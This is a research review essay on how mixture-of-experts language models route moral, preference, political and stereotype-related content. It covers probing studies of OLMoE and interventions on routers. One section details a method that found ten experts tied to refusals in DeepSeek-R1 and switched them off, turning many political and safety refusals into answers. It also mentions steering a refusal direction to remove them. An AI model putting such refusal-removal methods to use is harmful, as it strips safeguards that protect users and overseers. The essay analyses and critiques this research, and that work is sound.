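The most thorough search for value-laden content in single experts concerns morality rather than politics. In August 2026, Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMoE with OLMo-2 1B, a dense model from the same institute with the same number of layers, the same hidden-state length and about the same computation per token. The test used 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each of six concerns that underlie moral judgment according to psychology's Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one loyalty pair, a woman reports her company's illegal dumping to protect the community in the moral sentence, and reports its quarterly earnings to the board in the neutral one.

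In both models, a probe on the best whole layer distinguished moral from neutral sentences with 99.0% accuracy. To examine single experts, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the hidden state over all the tokens of a sentence, passed that average through all 64 experts in a layer and trained a separate probe on each expert's output. Each probe was trained on 192 pairs and tested on the other 48. The worst of the 1,024 probes scored 72%. In layer 14, the average was 93.0% and the worst expert scored 84.4%.

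The paper summarizes this evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For $n$ experts whose probes have accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a mean accuracy $\bar a$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |a_i - a_j|}{2 n^2 \bar a}$$

A Gini coefficient of 0 means that all the accuracies are equal. OLMoE's layers had coefficients from 0.016 to 0.023, and the paper counts only values above 0.20 as strong specialization. But no layer could reach 0.20. A probe that guesses is right half the time, so accuracies normally lie between 50% and 100%, and the most unequal mix of such values has a coefficient of about 0.17. If the probe for one expert detected moral content perfectly and the probes for the other 63 guessed, the layer's coefficient would be 0.015, lower than that of any OLMoE layer. The coefficient is therefore close to useless here, and the argument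 has to rest on the accuracies of the worst experts, which are high.

The small differences between experts may not be real either. With only 96 test sentences, chance alone would give their accuracies a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation in layer 14 was 2.8.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on 11 saved versions of OLMoE from different points in training. After 0.4% of training, the average accuracy in the best layer was already 92.1%, and it stayed between 92 and 94% from then on. The top five experts in consecutive versions usually had at most one expert in common, so there was no stable group of moral experts at any stage.

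A further test supports the view that moral content is spread across experts more strongly than the Gini coefficient does. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the router's scores and checked whether a probe trained on the layer's normal output still worked. In half of the layers, accuracy never fell below 60%, even with noise about 20 times as large as the ordinary variation in the scores. With that much noise, the router picks experts more or less at random, so moral content that depended on a few particular experts should have disappeared.

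### What the moral probes leave open

None of this shows that the experts do anything with moral content. Since all 64 received the same input, an expert with random weights might well have passed the information on. The paper did not test untrained experts or shuffled labels. In normal use, no expert processes the average of a sentence. The probing task also did not require distinguishing right from wrong, or left-wing from right-wing views.

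The router's preference is hard to interpret because the main text and an appendix define it differently. The largest difference between moral and neutral sentences was 1.8%, at expert 37 in layer 12. The main text defines this as a difference in average routing probability. With 64 experts, the average probability is 1.6%, so a difference of 1.8 points would not be negligible. The appendix defines the same figure as a difference in raw router scores and adds that selection frequencies differed by less than 0.5% in every layer, which would make the preference negligible.

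If the appendix is right, moral content can be decoded almost everywhere in OLMoE but barely affects which experts run. Ye and colleagues split the hidden state into a part that the router can read and a part that it cannot. Moral content could sit mostly in the second part, which would explain why it has so little effect on routing.

Reblitz-Richardson's other main finding is that moral content is more fragile in OLMoE than in the dense model, OLMo-2. The test adds random noise to the hidden state after a layer and records the smallest amount that brings the probe's accuracy below 60%. Averaged over all layers, this amount was 0.92 for OLMoE and 3.81 for OLMo-2, a ratio of 4.2, though a figure caption in the same paper gives 5.1. The ratio is rough because the test used only five noise levels, each about three times the one before.

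The paper calls its explanation "output dilution". The outputs of OLMoE's expert layers varied 74 times less, on average, than those of the dense model's feed-forward blocks, so the same noise overwhelms them more easily. The paper attributes the smaller variation to averaging over eight experts, but averaging eight unrelated outputs of equal size shrinks the result only by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, so most of the gap must come from something else. The two models also differ in training data, length of training and settings.

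More importantly, the test measures the size of a model's activations as much as how securely the model holds moral content, and Reblitz-Richardson calls it a "scale meter". Suppose a developer multiplied every activation in a model by ten and had each later step divide by ten. The model would write the same text but withstand ten times as much noise. The result is therefore weak evidence that moral behaviour is easier to break in a mixture of experts, though it is a practical reason not to reuse a dense model's intervention strength in a mixture. Reblitz-Richardson also predicts that light fine-tuning will disturb moral content more in mixtures, but has not tested this.

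### Preference features and their experts

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*. They fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral to follow user preferences, and report that small, stable sets of experts encode these preferences. Each training example had a system message before the user's request that described what a group of users wanted in style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness.

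The researchers first fine-tuned only the routers, then only the experts that the new routers selected most. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, router training produced most of the improvement. Overlap with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.31 to 0.35 after router training and to 0.37 after expert training. Changing which experts run can therefore change how a model answers, at least when training adjusts the routers in every layer.

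To find out what the fine-tuning had added, Islam and colleagues used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It takes the activations of both models on the same token, chooses one set of active features and uses them to rebuild both activations. Every feature $j$ has one vector for the tuned model and another for the original, and the lengths of the two vectors show which model the feature belongs to:

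$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{original}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\text{original}}\|)} + 1\right)$$

A feature that matters equally in both models scores 0.5, and one that exists only in the tuned model scores 1. The researchers kept features that scored at least 0.9, meaning the original model's vector is at most a fifth as long as the tuned model's. They examined one layer per model, the middle layer where fine-tuning changed routing most. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 157 of 65,536 features met this threshold.

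A language model then described each feature in words, and the same model predicted from the description alone where the feature would be active. The F1 scores were 0.63 to 0.70, about what always answering "active" would score. The descriptions were clearly informative only for the strongest activations, where the scores were 0.81 to 0.88.

For each feature, the researchers next looked for experts that ran more often on tokens where the feature was active than on other tokens in the same texts. One feature in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to words about an audience's expertise. Expert 101 in layer 25 ran on 52% of that feature's tokens, compared with the 6.25% expected if the router used all experts equally. In OLMoE, a single expert ran on 91% of the tokens for a feature for precise technical language, compared with 12.5% under equal use.

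The mapping for Qwen3-30B-A3B had a stability score of 0.81, which measures the agreement between mappings made from different samples of the same texts. Random choices among 128 experts would almost never agree, so this is good evidence that the links are real. Distinctiveness, one minus the average overlap between the experts of different features, was 0.94. Assigning each feature an expert at random would give 0.99, so preference features share experts about eight times as often as chance would predict, although Islam and colleagues treat 0.94 as very high. The study also doesn't compare these features with ones unrelated to preferences, which might have equally stable experts.

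### The two interventions

Islam and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the features and experts affect the model's behaviour. In one, they replaced the tuned model's activations at the chosen layer with the original model's, added back only the preference features, and measured how far the next-word probabilities were from those of the intact tuned model. In all three models, adding back the preference features reduced this distance more than adding back the same number of random features that were active equally often. The preference features therefore carry part of what the model learned in fine-tuning. The experiment did not intervene on individual experts, so it provides no evidence about them.

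In the other experiment, the researchers raised the original model's router scores for the experts linked to each kind of preference by two standard deviations, so that the router selected them more often. This brought the model's next-word probabilities closer to those of the tuned model than raising the scores of random experts did.

This could happen even if the experts encode no preference. Forcing a model to use random experts damages its output, whereas boosting experts it already uses on such text changes the output less. The boosted model could end up nearer to the tuned one simply because its output is less damaged, and ruling this out would require a comparison with the untouched original. The test is also partly circular. The researchers chose the experts partly by how often the tuned router selects them, so making the original router select them more often copies part of the fine-tuning.

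The paper also calls these experts necessary for personalized behaviour, but nobody removed them to test this. Both experiments measured word probabilities, which can change a lot without changing the generated text, as Athmaram and colleagues found with words about money.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Reblitz-Richardson's probes tested whether an expert's output contains moral information when the expert is made to run. Islam and colleagues recorded which experts the router selects at the exact tokens where a narrow feature is active. The only comparable figure in Reblitz-Richardson's study is the difference in selection frequencies, averaged over all the moral sentences.

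A strong link between one feature and one expert could disappear in that average. Suppose OLMoE has a feature for betrayal that is active in one of every 20 moral sentences, on one of the sentence's 12 tokens, and that the router sends 91% of those tokens to one expert, as it did for technical language, instead of 12.5%. The expert's selection rate over all the moral text would rise by only about 0.33 percentage points (78.5/(12 × 20)). That is within the range that Reblitz-Richardson regards as no preference, so both results could be true of the same model.

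Fine-tuning could also explain part of the difference. Reblitz-Richardson studied a model with no chat training. Islam and colleagues let fine-tuning alter only the most-selected experts and kept only the features it had added, so their method could have produced some of the concentration they found. Training all the experts equally, or mapping features that existed before fine-tuning, would show how much of the concentration came from the method.

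Evidence from a dense model suggests that chat training changes which political features a model uses. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 prompts before and after chat training. Features for partisan policy talk were occasionally active before the training and never after it, and the number of different features in use fell from 706 to 244. A map of political experts in a base model may therefore be a poor guide to its chat version.

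The preference prompts and moral sentences also differ in content. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, more than 80% of the preference features were active mainly on the system message, which states the preference in words such as "audience", "expert" and "advanced". Routers are known to respond to particular words, so an expert may receive the word "advanced" without having learned anything about writing for advanced readers. The moral sentences share no such vocabulary, since their topics range from storm shelters to job promotions.

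The measure seems to me the wrong place to look for a contradiction, and the content the right place to look for an explanation.

### Moral content or moral words

A component that seems to respond to moral content may be responding to something else. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examined this problem in 14 dense models. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the model's answer could be responding to any of the three.

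To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases, one better and one worse, and five annotators checked what each pair was about. Of the 227 pairs they kept, 80 were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Another 107 involved other norms, such as prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The remaining 40 described things, such as a harvest, rather than anyone's conduct. The models completed every phrase with and without the word "morally".

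Liga and colleagues had already identified, in each model, ten attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) that affected moral answers. They found them by copying a head's output from the better version of a phrase into the worse one and recording how far the answer shifted. On the new pairs, these heads carried about the same share of the total effect for moral judgments as for judgments by other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. Removing the heads cut the models' preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other norms. The models use these heads just as much to judge rudeness and carelessness as to judge morality, so researchers using only moral prompts would have mislabelled them as moral heads.

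Features from sparse autoencoders did worse. In one Llama model, 91 features separated moral from neutral prompts, with an average activation of 0.150 on the moral ones and 0.001 on the neutral ones. The researchers swapped the last words, so that the neutral prompts ended in "morally" and the moral prompts in "typically". Activation rose to 0.096 on the neutral prompts and fell to 0.007 on the moral ones, which suggests that the features were mostly detecting the word "morally".

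The models represent morality as a category, but this representation has a small effect on their moral verdicts. When they completed the phrase "is a matter of", the kind of norm they gave the highest probability matched the annotators' choice for 81 to 92% of prompts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction that carries this information weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% and weakened other verdicts less or not at all.

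This study examined dense models and focused mainly on attention, so it cannot show what experts respond to. Its warning still applies to the OLMoE probes, because they also compared moral sentences with neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson's filter removed explicit moral keywords only from the neutral sentences, so a probe could have scored well partly by detecting moral vocabulary. This weakens the claim that OLMoE's experts encode morality, but it does not support the idea of a moral expert, because whatever the probes detected was present in every expert.

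Political text has even more cue words. American conservatives often say "death tax" where others say "estate tax". An expert that handles the word "death" would run more often on the conservative version, so researchers could mistake it for a conservative expert, even though it would run just as readily on an obituary.

### Left and right

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study of how a mixture-of-experts model routes matched left-wing and right-wing statements, so it is unknown whether partisan stance affects the choice of experts. The closest studies either examine a different part of the model or measure something other than stance.

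Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They computed a direction in the hidden state for each moral foundation. One of their comparisons used breaches of social convention, which are a better control than neutral sentences. Adding these directions changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. It also changed their answers to a question with options from very liberal to very conservative, in line with the known association between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

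These directions act on the whole hidden state, which combines the outputs of attention, all the selected experts and every earlier layer, so the result cannot be credited to any expert. The evidence for the chat version of Qwen3-30B-A3B is also weak. It was the only model in which some foundations failed to produce a clean response. It also got 26% on a four-choice exam scored in a similar way, which is about chance, so this kind of scoring probably does not suit it.

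The most direct evidence on partisanship comes from a dense model. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, a single direction separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shifting the hidden state along that direction could turn a sentence about Medicare for All into praise or an attack, depending on which way it was shifted. Members of the two parties also tweet about different subjects, so part of the separation may reflect topic. Testing for topic effects and for memorization by the probes matters as much in a mixture-of-experts model as in a dense one.

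The tweets are public, and running them through an open-weight mixture while recording the selected experts would take little compute. But topic would be an even greater problem in that experiment. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) cites earlier work that found routing in chat-trained models depends more on topic than on behaviour. Lee and Choi, in *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*, report that routing responds to demographic content, so a tweet that mentions immigrants or veterans could change the route whatever its author thinks of them.

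*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) built a small mixture-of-experts model to predict how people from different groups would rate text. On one task, an expert specialized in the views of conservatives, but also in those of African Americans and people with master's degrees. The experts therefore did not divide along political lines, even though the model was designed around group perspectives.

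A useful study of stance would need pairs of statements that differ as little as possible besides their politics. "Congress should raise the minimum wage this year" and "Congress should freeze the minimum wage this year" differ in one word. That word could itself change the route, so the set would also need pairs in which "raise" is the conservative choice, as it often is for the defence budget. The study could then compare routes only for the words after the edited one, which are identical in both versions. If those routes differed in the same way between the liberal and conservative versions across wages, defence and other issues, the router would be responding to stance.

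## Switching off experts linked to political refusals in DeepSeek-R1

Researchers have tested political refusal more directly than partisan stance, by switching experts off and reading what the model writes. In *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it declines many questions about Chinese politics. The researchers looked for experts linked to these refusals and switched off ten of them. R1 then answered about 40% of the questions it had refused.

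R1 has 58 layers with experts. Each of these layers has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, from which the router selects eight. R1 therefore has 14,848 routed experts, and the ten were 0.07% of them.

### How the researchers found the ten experts

Dahlke and colleagues at the German firm TNG Technology Consulting built 756 questions from a single template, which asked what happened in a given place at a given time. The times included every year from 1980 to 2025, "yesterday" and "last month". The places included Paris, Heathrow, the Berlin Wall, Beijing and Shanghai.

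R1 responded in three ways. Sometimes it skipped its reasoning and gave a stock apology, which the researchers classed as a refusal. Sometimes it skipped its reasoning but still answered, which they called an aligned answer because they thought R1 had learned to do this late in training. Otherwise it reasoned before answering.

For each question, they counted how many of the prompt's tokens each expert processed. They averaged these counts over the refused questions and subtracted the average for the others:

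$$d_i = \bar c_i^{\,\text{refused}} - \bar c_i^{\,\text{other}}$$

Only a few experts stood out, and the researchers chose the ten with the largest differences. Whenever the router selected one of these ten, the researchers removed its output and scaled up the other selected experts to compensate, without running a substitute expert. In a separate experiment, they forced the ten to run on every token.

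| Intervention | Questions | Refusals that became answers | Answers that became refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen experts off | 756 from the template | about 40% | none |
| Ten random experts off | 756 from the template | about 9% | about 1% |
| Ten chosen experts off | 1,360 on sensitive topics | 52% | about 1.3% |
| Ten chosen experts forced on | 756 from the template | about 3% | about 10% of aligned answers, 3.6% of reasoned ones |

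The third row is the most impressive because the researchers chose the experts using one rigid template, yet switching them off worked at least as well on prompts with quite different wording. Switching off the experts also changed the text R1 wrote, not only the probabilities of words.

By the four tests of localization, the ten experts are selective for refused questions, but only because the researchers chose them for that. Nobody trained a probe on their outputs, so decodability is unknown. The experts are necessary for only some refusals, since about half still occur when they are switched off. They are weakly sufficient at best, because forcing them to activate produced refusals in no more than about a tenth of cases.

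The remaining refusals could depend on other routed experts, on the shared experts or on attention. Dahlke and colleagues mostly switched off only ten experts, to limit side effects, and they don't report results for 20 or 50. If a few dozen experts accounted for nearly all refusals, an auditor would still have a short list to inspect. If switching off more experts never removed more than about half of the refusals, the rest would have to come from other parts of the model, such as the shared experts or attention.

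### China, refusal or skipped reasoning

The template questions vary only in time and place, so an expert that responds to Chinese city names could easily be mistaken for a refusal expert. R1 usually reasoned about events of the 1980s and 1990s, but it refused when the place was Beijing or Shanghai. Suppose a question has eight tokens and an expert runs only on the names of those two cities. If 80% of the refused questions and 5% of the others name one of them, the expert runs an average of 0.75 more times per refused question than per other question. An evenly used expert runs an average of 0.25 times in eight tokens, so the city expert would be near the top of the list.

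Switching off an expert that recognizes Chinese places might well reduce refusals too, because R1 would be less likely to detect that a question was about China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) varied the setting of political requests while keeping their substance fixed, and estimated a refusal rate about 62 percentage points higher for China than for other countries. Such an expert would therefore be one of the causes of refusal, but it would presumably also run on questions about restaurants in Shanghai.

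Dahlke and colleagues argue that the result on the 1,360 prompts rules this out because it shows the experts correspond to refusal in general. But Webster compiled those prompts, in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, to cover topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, with about 20 prompts per topic. R1 censored about 85% of them, and Webster notes that the rest were generally not specific enough to China. Chinese topics and refusal therefore also coincide in this set, so an expert that responds to Chinese politics would pass the test too. The template offers some evidence against a pure China effect, because R1 also refused some questions about recent events at the Berlin Wall, and at least one of those refusals flipped.

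A better test would compare censored and answered questions on the same topic. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked R1 about 96 sensitive topics, with 30 questions on each. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, which leaves no answered questions to compare. But it censored only two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward and 77% of those on the Dalai Lama. An expert that ran more on the 20 censored questions about the Great Leap Forward than on the other ten would be a much more convincing refusal expert.

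Some of the refusals may not have been political censorship. Naseh and colleagues gave 1,156 prompts from Webster's collection to o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, and it censored about 83% of them. Many of the prompts ask for something harmful and are only incidentally set in China. The 52% therefore mixes political censorship with ordinary safety refusals, and Dahlke and colleagues don't separate the two. A flip rate for the roughly 200 prompts that o3-mini-high didn't censor would better measure the effect on political censorship.

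The ten experts might also be linked more to skipping reasoning than to refusing. R1's refusals and its aligned answers both lack reasoning, and forcing the experts on had more effect on reasoning than on refusal. About 17% of the answers that R1 had previously reasoned about changed type. Most of these became aligned answers, and only 3.6% became refusals.

The selection method may have encouraged this. The paper says the researchers compared refused questions with all the others, but their blog post, also called *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025), says they compared them only with questions the model answered after reasoning. In the blog post's version, the refused questions differ from the others in both refusal and skipped reasoning, so an expert linked to skipped reasoning would score as well as one linked to refusal.

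Skipping the reasoning and refusing to answer are separable behaviours, at least in a related model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a dense 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and that also gives refusals with empty reasoning. When the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only 3. Because this model is dense, its refusals also show that this style of refusal doesn't require a mixture of experts.

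### The random comparison

The difference between 40% and 9% is large, but the 9% comes from switching off one random set of ten experts. Switching off another set might have flipped 3% of the refusals, or 20%. The paper also doesn't report how many refusals flip when the unmodified R1 answers the same questions again, so part of the 9% could be ordinary variation between runs.

More importantly, the random experts probably ran much less often than the chosen ones. In an eight-token question, ten random experts would run an average of 2.5 times in total. The chosen experts ran unusually often on the questions that R1 refused. If each ran on half the tokens, they would run 40 times in total, so switching them off would remove 16 times as many expert outputs. A fairer comparison would use experts that run as often as the chosen ones on refused questions, but run just as often on answered questions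 as on refused ones.

A second experiment in the paper does suggest that the choice of experts matters. Dahlke and colleagues found ten experts linked to reasoning in English, and switching them off made R1 reason in Chinese on 10.75% of the test prompts. Switching off ten unrelated experts had this effect on only one prompt (0.25%). The difference is much larger than for refusals, which seem easy to disturb by switching off almost any experts.

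Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, applied a much stricter standard to Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model, Command A+. They chose six families of 16 experts in advance, three for languages and three for mathematics, code and general ability, and compared removing each family with removing about ten random sets of the same size. A family counted as a module only if removing it had an effect more than two standard deviations above the random average and the largest side effect was no more than a third of the intended effect.

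Only the Arabic family clearly passed. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 8.2 to 49. The passing threshold, set by removing random sets of experts, was about 16, so removing arbitrary experts can also do considerable damage. Whether the other families passed depended on the measurement. The Spanish family passed on one collection of texts, but on another its removal harmed Arabic nearly as much as the rule allowed. Removing the code family made code much harder to predict but had no detectable effect on a small set of programming exercises.

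Salomone and colleagues didn't test refusal, so their result can't be compared directly with that of Dahlke and colleagues, but it shows why one random set and one measure of refusal aren't enough. A comparable test on R1 would also have to check whether switching off the ten experts weakens refusals of dangerous requests unrelated to China. If it did, the experts would be linked to refusal in general rather than to political censorship in particular.

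To check for side effects, Dahlke and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions in eight categories. The average of the seven category scores they list rose from 8.72 to 8.97 out of 10. About two-thirds of the gain came from coding, which rose from 7.44 to 8.56. There is no obvious reason why switching off refusal experts would improve coding, so that increase is probably noise, and noise that large could easily hide a small loss.

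The absence of visible damage is weak evidence that the ten experts have a narrow function, because removing almost any ten experts from R1 might look harmless. R1 runs 464 routed experts on each token, and the intervention removes at most ten of them. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed the seven highest-weighted of the eight selected experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, this lowered the probability of the correct next token by at most about 8% on average.

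Engmann and colleagues also tested whether routing statistics predict which experts matter. In three models, including the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite, neither an expert's overall rate of use nor three similar measures reliably predicted how much removing it would change the next-token prediction. Dahlke and colleagues used a more specific measure, a difference between two groups of prompts. They followed it with an intervention, without which their list of ten experts would have been very weak evidence of which experts matter.

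### What counts as an answer

The study counts a refusal as flipped if R1 gives any answer at all. In one of the paper's examples, R1 first refused to say what happened "yesterday" at the Berlin Wall. With the ten experts off, it replied that the wall fell on November 9, 1989, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

Counting refusals is even less informative for Chinese politics. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors but other models treat as harmless. R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a scripted statement favourable to the Chinese state in 97.3% of its responses, and explicitly refused in only 2.7%. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan has always been part of China. Under Dahlke and colleagues' definitions, this is an aligned answer, not a refusal. If switching off the experts replaced a refusal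 with this statement, Dahlke and colleagues would count the change as a success.

How often this happened is unknown, because the researchers didn't score the new answers for accuracy or slant. A return to visible reasoning wouldn't settle the matter either, since *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that R1 often mentions sensitive content in its reasoning and then omits it from the answer. A fluent answer can also be false. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model told researchers there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed.

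The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few experts influence whether R1 apologizes, but almost no evidence about how they affect what R1 says about China. The effect on what R1 says matters more to someone worried about propaganda, and human raters could assess it with fairly little effort by comparing the flipped answers with what R1 says when it isn't censoring.

### Replications and later work

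As of early December 2026, no replication of the political result appears to have been published, on R1 or any other mixture-of-experts model. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of the method and also chooses experts by differences in how often they run. Its main test was whether a model relies on a supplied document or on its own memory. The researchers gave models the same questions with and without a document and counted expert use only on the words of the question, so differences in the questions' wording could not drive the result.

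Promoting some of these experts and suppressing others raised reliance on the document by up to 27 percentage points. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the score on one set of questions with altered facts rose from 81% to 97%, while the score on an ordinary reading test stayed at 95%. The gains were much smaller in OLMoE, and one score fell. The paper also reports that safety refusals depend heavily on a few experts. These results make it more plausible that routing counts can find experts that affect a model's answers, but none of the results concerns political content.

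In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) shifted the hidden state of Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, along a direction associated with refusal instead of switching off experts. They report that this removed almost all refusals on politically sensitive topics, even when answers that repeat the government's position were counted as refusals. Switching off ten experts in R1 removed a smaller share of refusals under a less strict definition, but the models differ, so this doesn't prove that the hidden state is a better place to intervene.

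The original group, TNG Technology Consulting, seems to have stopped working on refusal. Its *AI Research* page lists merged models and robotics but no further work on the subject. One of the merged models could still provide a useful test. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) put all of R1's routed experts into DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general-purpose model with the same architecture, and kept V3's attention, routers and shared experts. The hybrid reasoned about as well as R1 and used about 40% fewer tokens. The paper does not report on the hybrid's refusals.

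Those refusals would be informative because R1 and V3 differ so much. Naseh and colleagues reported that the original V3 censored only 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 censored. If the hybrid censored nearly as many as R1, the routed experts would be the likely source. If it behaved like V3, the source could be R1's attention or shared experts, or V3's routers might not select the experts that matter. Adding R1's routers to the hybrid would help to distinguish these explanations, and the weights of all three models are public.

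## Changing routes to change stereotypes and subjects

Researchers can also test experts by altering the router's scores, without switching any experts off. Some experts then run more often or contribute more to a layer's output, and the researchers look for a change in the model's behaviour. In 2026, one group used this method to try to weaken stereotypes, and another used it to try to push a model towards subjects such as religion and money. Neither group measured political stance, but both tested the assumption that content with its own routes will change when the routes do, which any plan to control stance through routing relies on.

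### Demographic words and routing

*Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) studied five models: OLMoE, Mixtral, Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. Lee and Choi published the first version in March as *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*, and the October revision replaces several of its results.

The researchers wrote 576 neutral prompts, such as "The nurse said that", and 3,280 demographic ones, such as "The Muslim nurse said that". The descriptors cover nine kinds of group, including political ones (conservative, liberal, moderate and progressive). But they recorded routing only for the first 2,000 prompts in the file, which cover gender, race, religion and nationality, so how the word "conservative" changes a route is still unknown.

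Three measures compare the routes. Take a layer that selects one expert per token. Write $p_i$ for the fraction of tokens in demographic prompts that go to expert $i$, $q_i$ for the fraction in neutral prompts, and $r_i$ for the fraction in both sets together. In their standard forms, the measures are:

$$\text{activation rate difference}_i = p_i - q_i$$

$$\text{pointwise mutual information}_i = \ln \frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

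$$\text{Jensen–Shannon divergence} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

Suppose the layer has four experts, and the two sets of prompts contain equal amounts of text:

| Expert | Neutral prompts | Demographic prompts | Activation rate difference | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% | +15 points | 0.21 |
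| 2 | 25% | 30% | +5 points | 0.09 |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | −5 points | −0.12 |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | −15 points | −0.56 |

Experts 1 and 4 show the same difference in points, but pointwise mutual information is much larger for expert 4 because it measures proportional change. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a single number for the whole layer, here 0.028 on a scale from 0 for identical routing to 0.69 for routing with no experts in common. It therefore cannot help to choose between experts in the same layer, and each expert's final score depends only on the other two measures.

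Pointwise mutual information also has trouble with experts that never activate on one set of prompts, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Lee and colleagues add a tiny constant to avoid this, but these experts still get enormous values. When they tried a gentler correction, the top eight experts in each layer stayed mostly the same. But in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the new ranking of all the experts had almost no correlation with the old one (0.05), so the top of the ranking is more trustworthy than the rest.

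All five models routed demographic prompts differently from neutral ones, but part of the difference may be unrelated to social groups. The demographic prompts are 1.2 to 1.7 tokens longer on average, and one of their five templates has no neutral version. The neutral prompts also have no adjective before the profession, so "the tall nurse" might change the route as much as "the Muslim nurse" does. A set of prompts with ordinary adjectives would have settled this with little extra work.

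### Stereotypes barely move

To reduce stereotyping, the researchers lowered the routing probability of high-scoring experts in selected layers. The parameter λ controls the strength of this reduction, and an expert whose score reaches 1/λ stops running in those layers. The reduction applies to every token, whether or not the text mentions a social group.

The main test was CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs of similar sentences in which one sentence fits a stereotype better than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence a higher average probability per token. A model with no preference would score 50%. For each model, the researchers used 300 of the pairs to choose the layers and the strength. They also replaced the experts' scores with random ones for comparison.

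| Model | Tokens with a changed set of experts | Stereotype preference before | Change with real scores | Change with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 99.7% | 68.4% | −0.6 points | −0.3 points |
| Mixtral | 17.3% | 67.0% | −0.5 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60.7% | 65.6% | −1.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.4% | 60.5% | −0.8 points | −1.5 points |

None of the changes with real scores is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The confidence intervals rule out falls of more than 2.2 points. The revision does not find the effect reported in the March version, a fall of 4.4 points in OLMoE together with a loss of 6.3 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

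Many pairs switched in each direction, which the score does not show. In OLMoE, 40 pairs switched from the stereotypical sentence to the other one, and 31 switched the opposite way. The routing change therefore affects individual sentences, but in no consistent direction.

The intervention on OLMoE was less drastic than the figure of 99.7% suggests. It altered only one of the model's 16 layers, and the old and new sets of experts overlapped by 0.46 on average (experts in both sets divided by experts in either), so about five of the eight selected experts stayed the same. The intervention therefore replaced about three of the 128 experts that OLMoE runs on each token across all its layers. Engmann and colleagues had removed seven of the eight selected experts from one layer of the same model with little effect on its predictions, so a small effect here is unsurprising.

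Stronger versions did no better. Raising λ to 6 made OLMoE much worse at predicting text, with a perplexity up to 1.45 times the original, but its stereotype preference stayed within 1.3 points of the starting level. Masking up to 30 experts across all layers also changed the preference by at most 1.3 points in any model. Thirty experts are 3% of OLMoE's total and 0.5% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's. In DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, switching off 0.07% of the routed experts had turned about 40% of refusals into answers. This may be because a refusal depends largely on the first few words of a response, while stereotypes are associations between many words, and a model could store those associations in many places.

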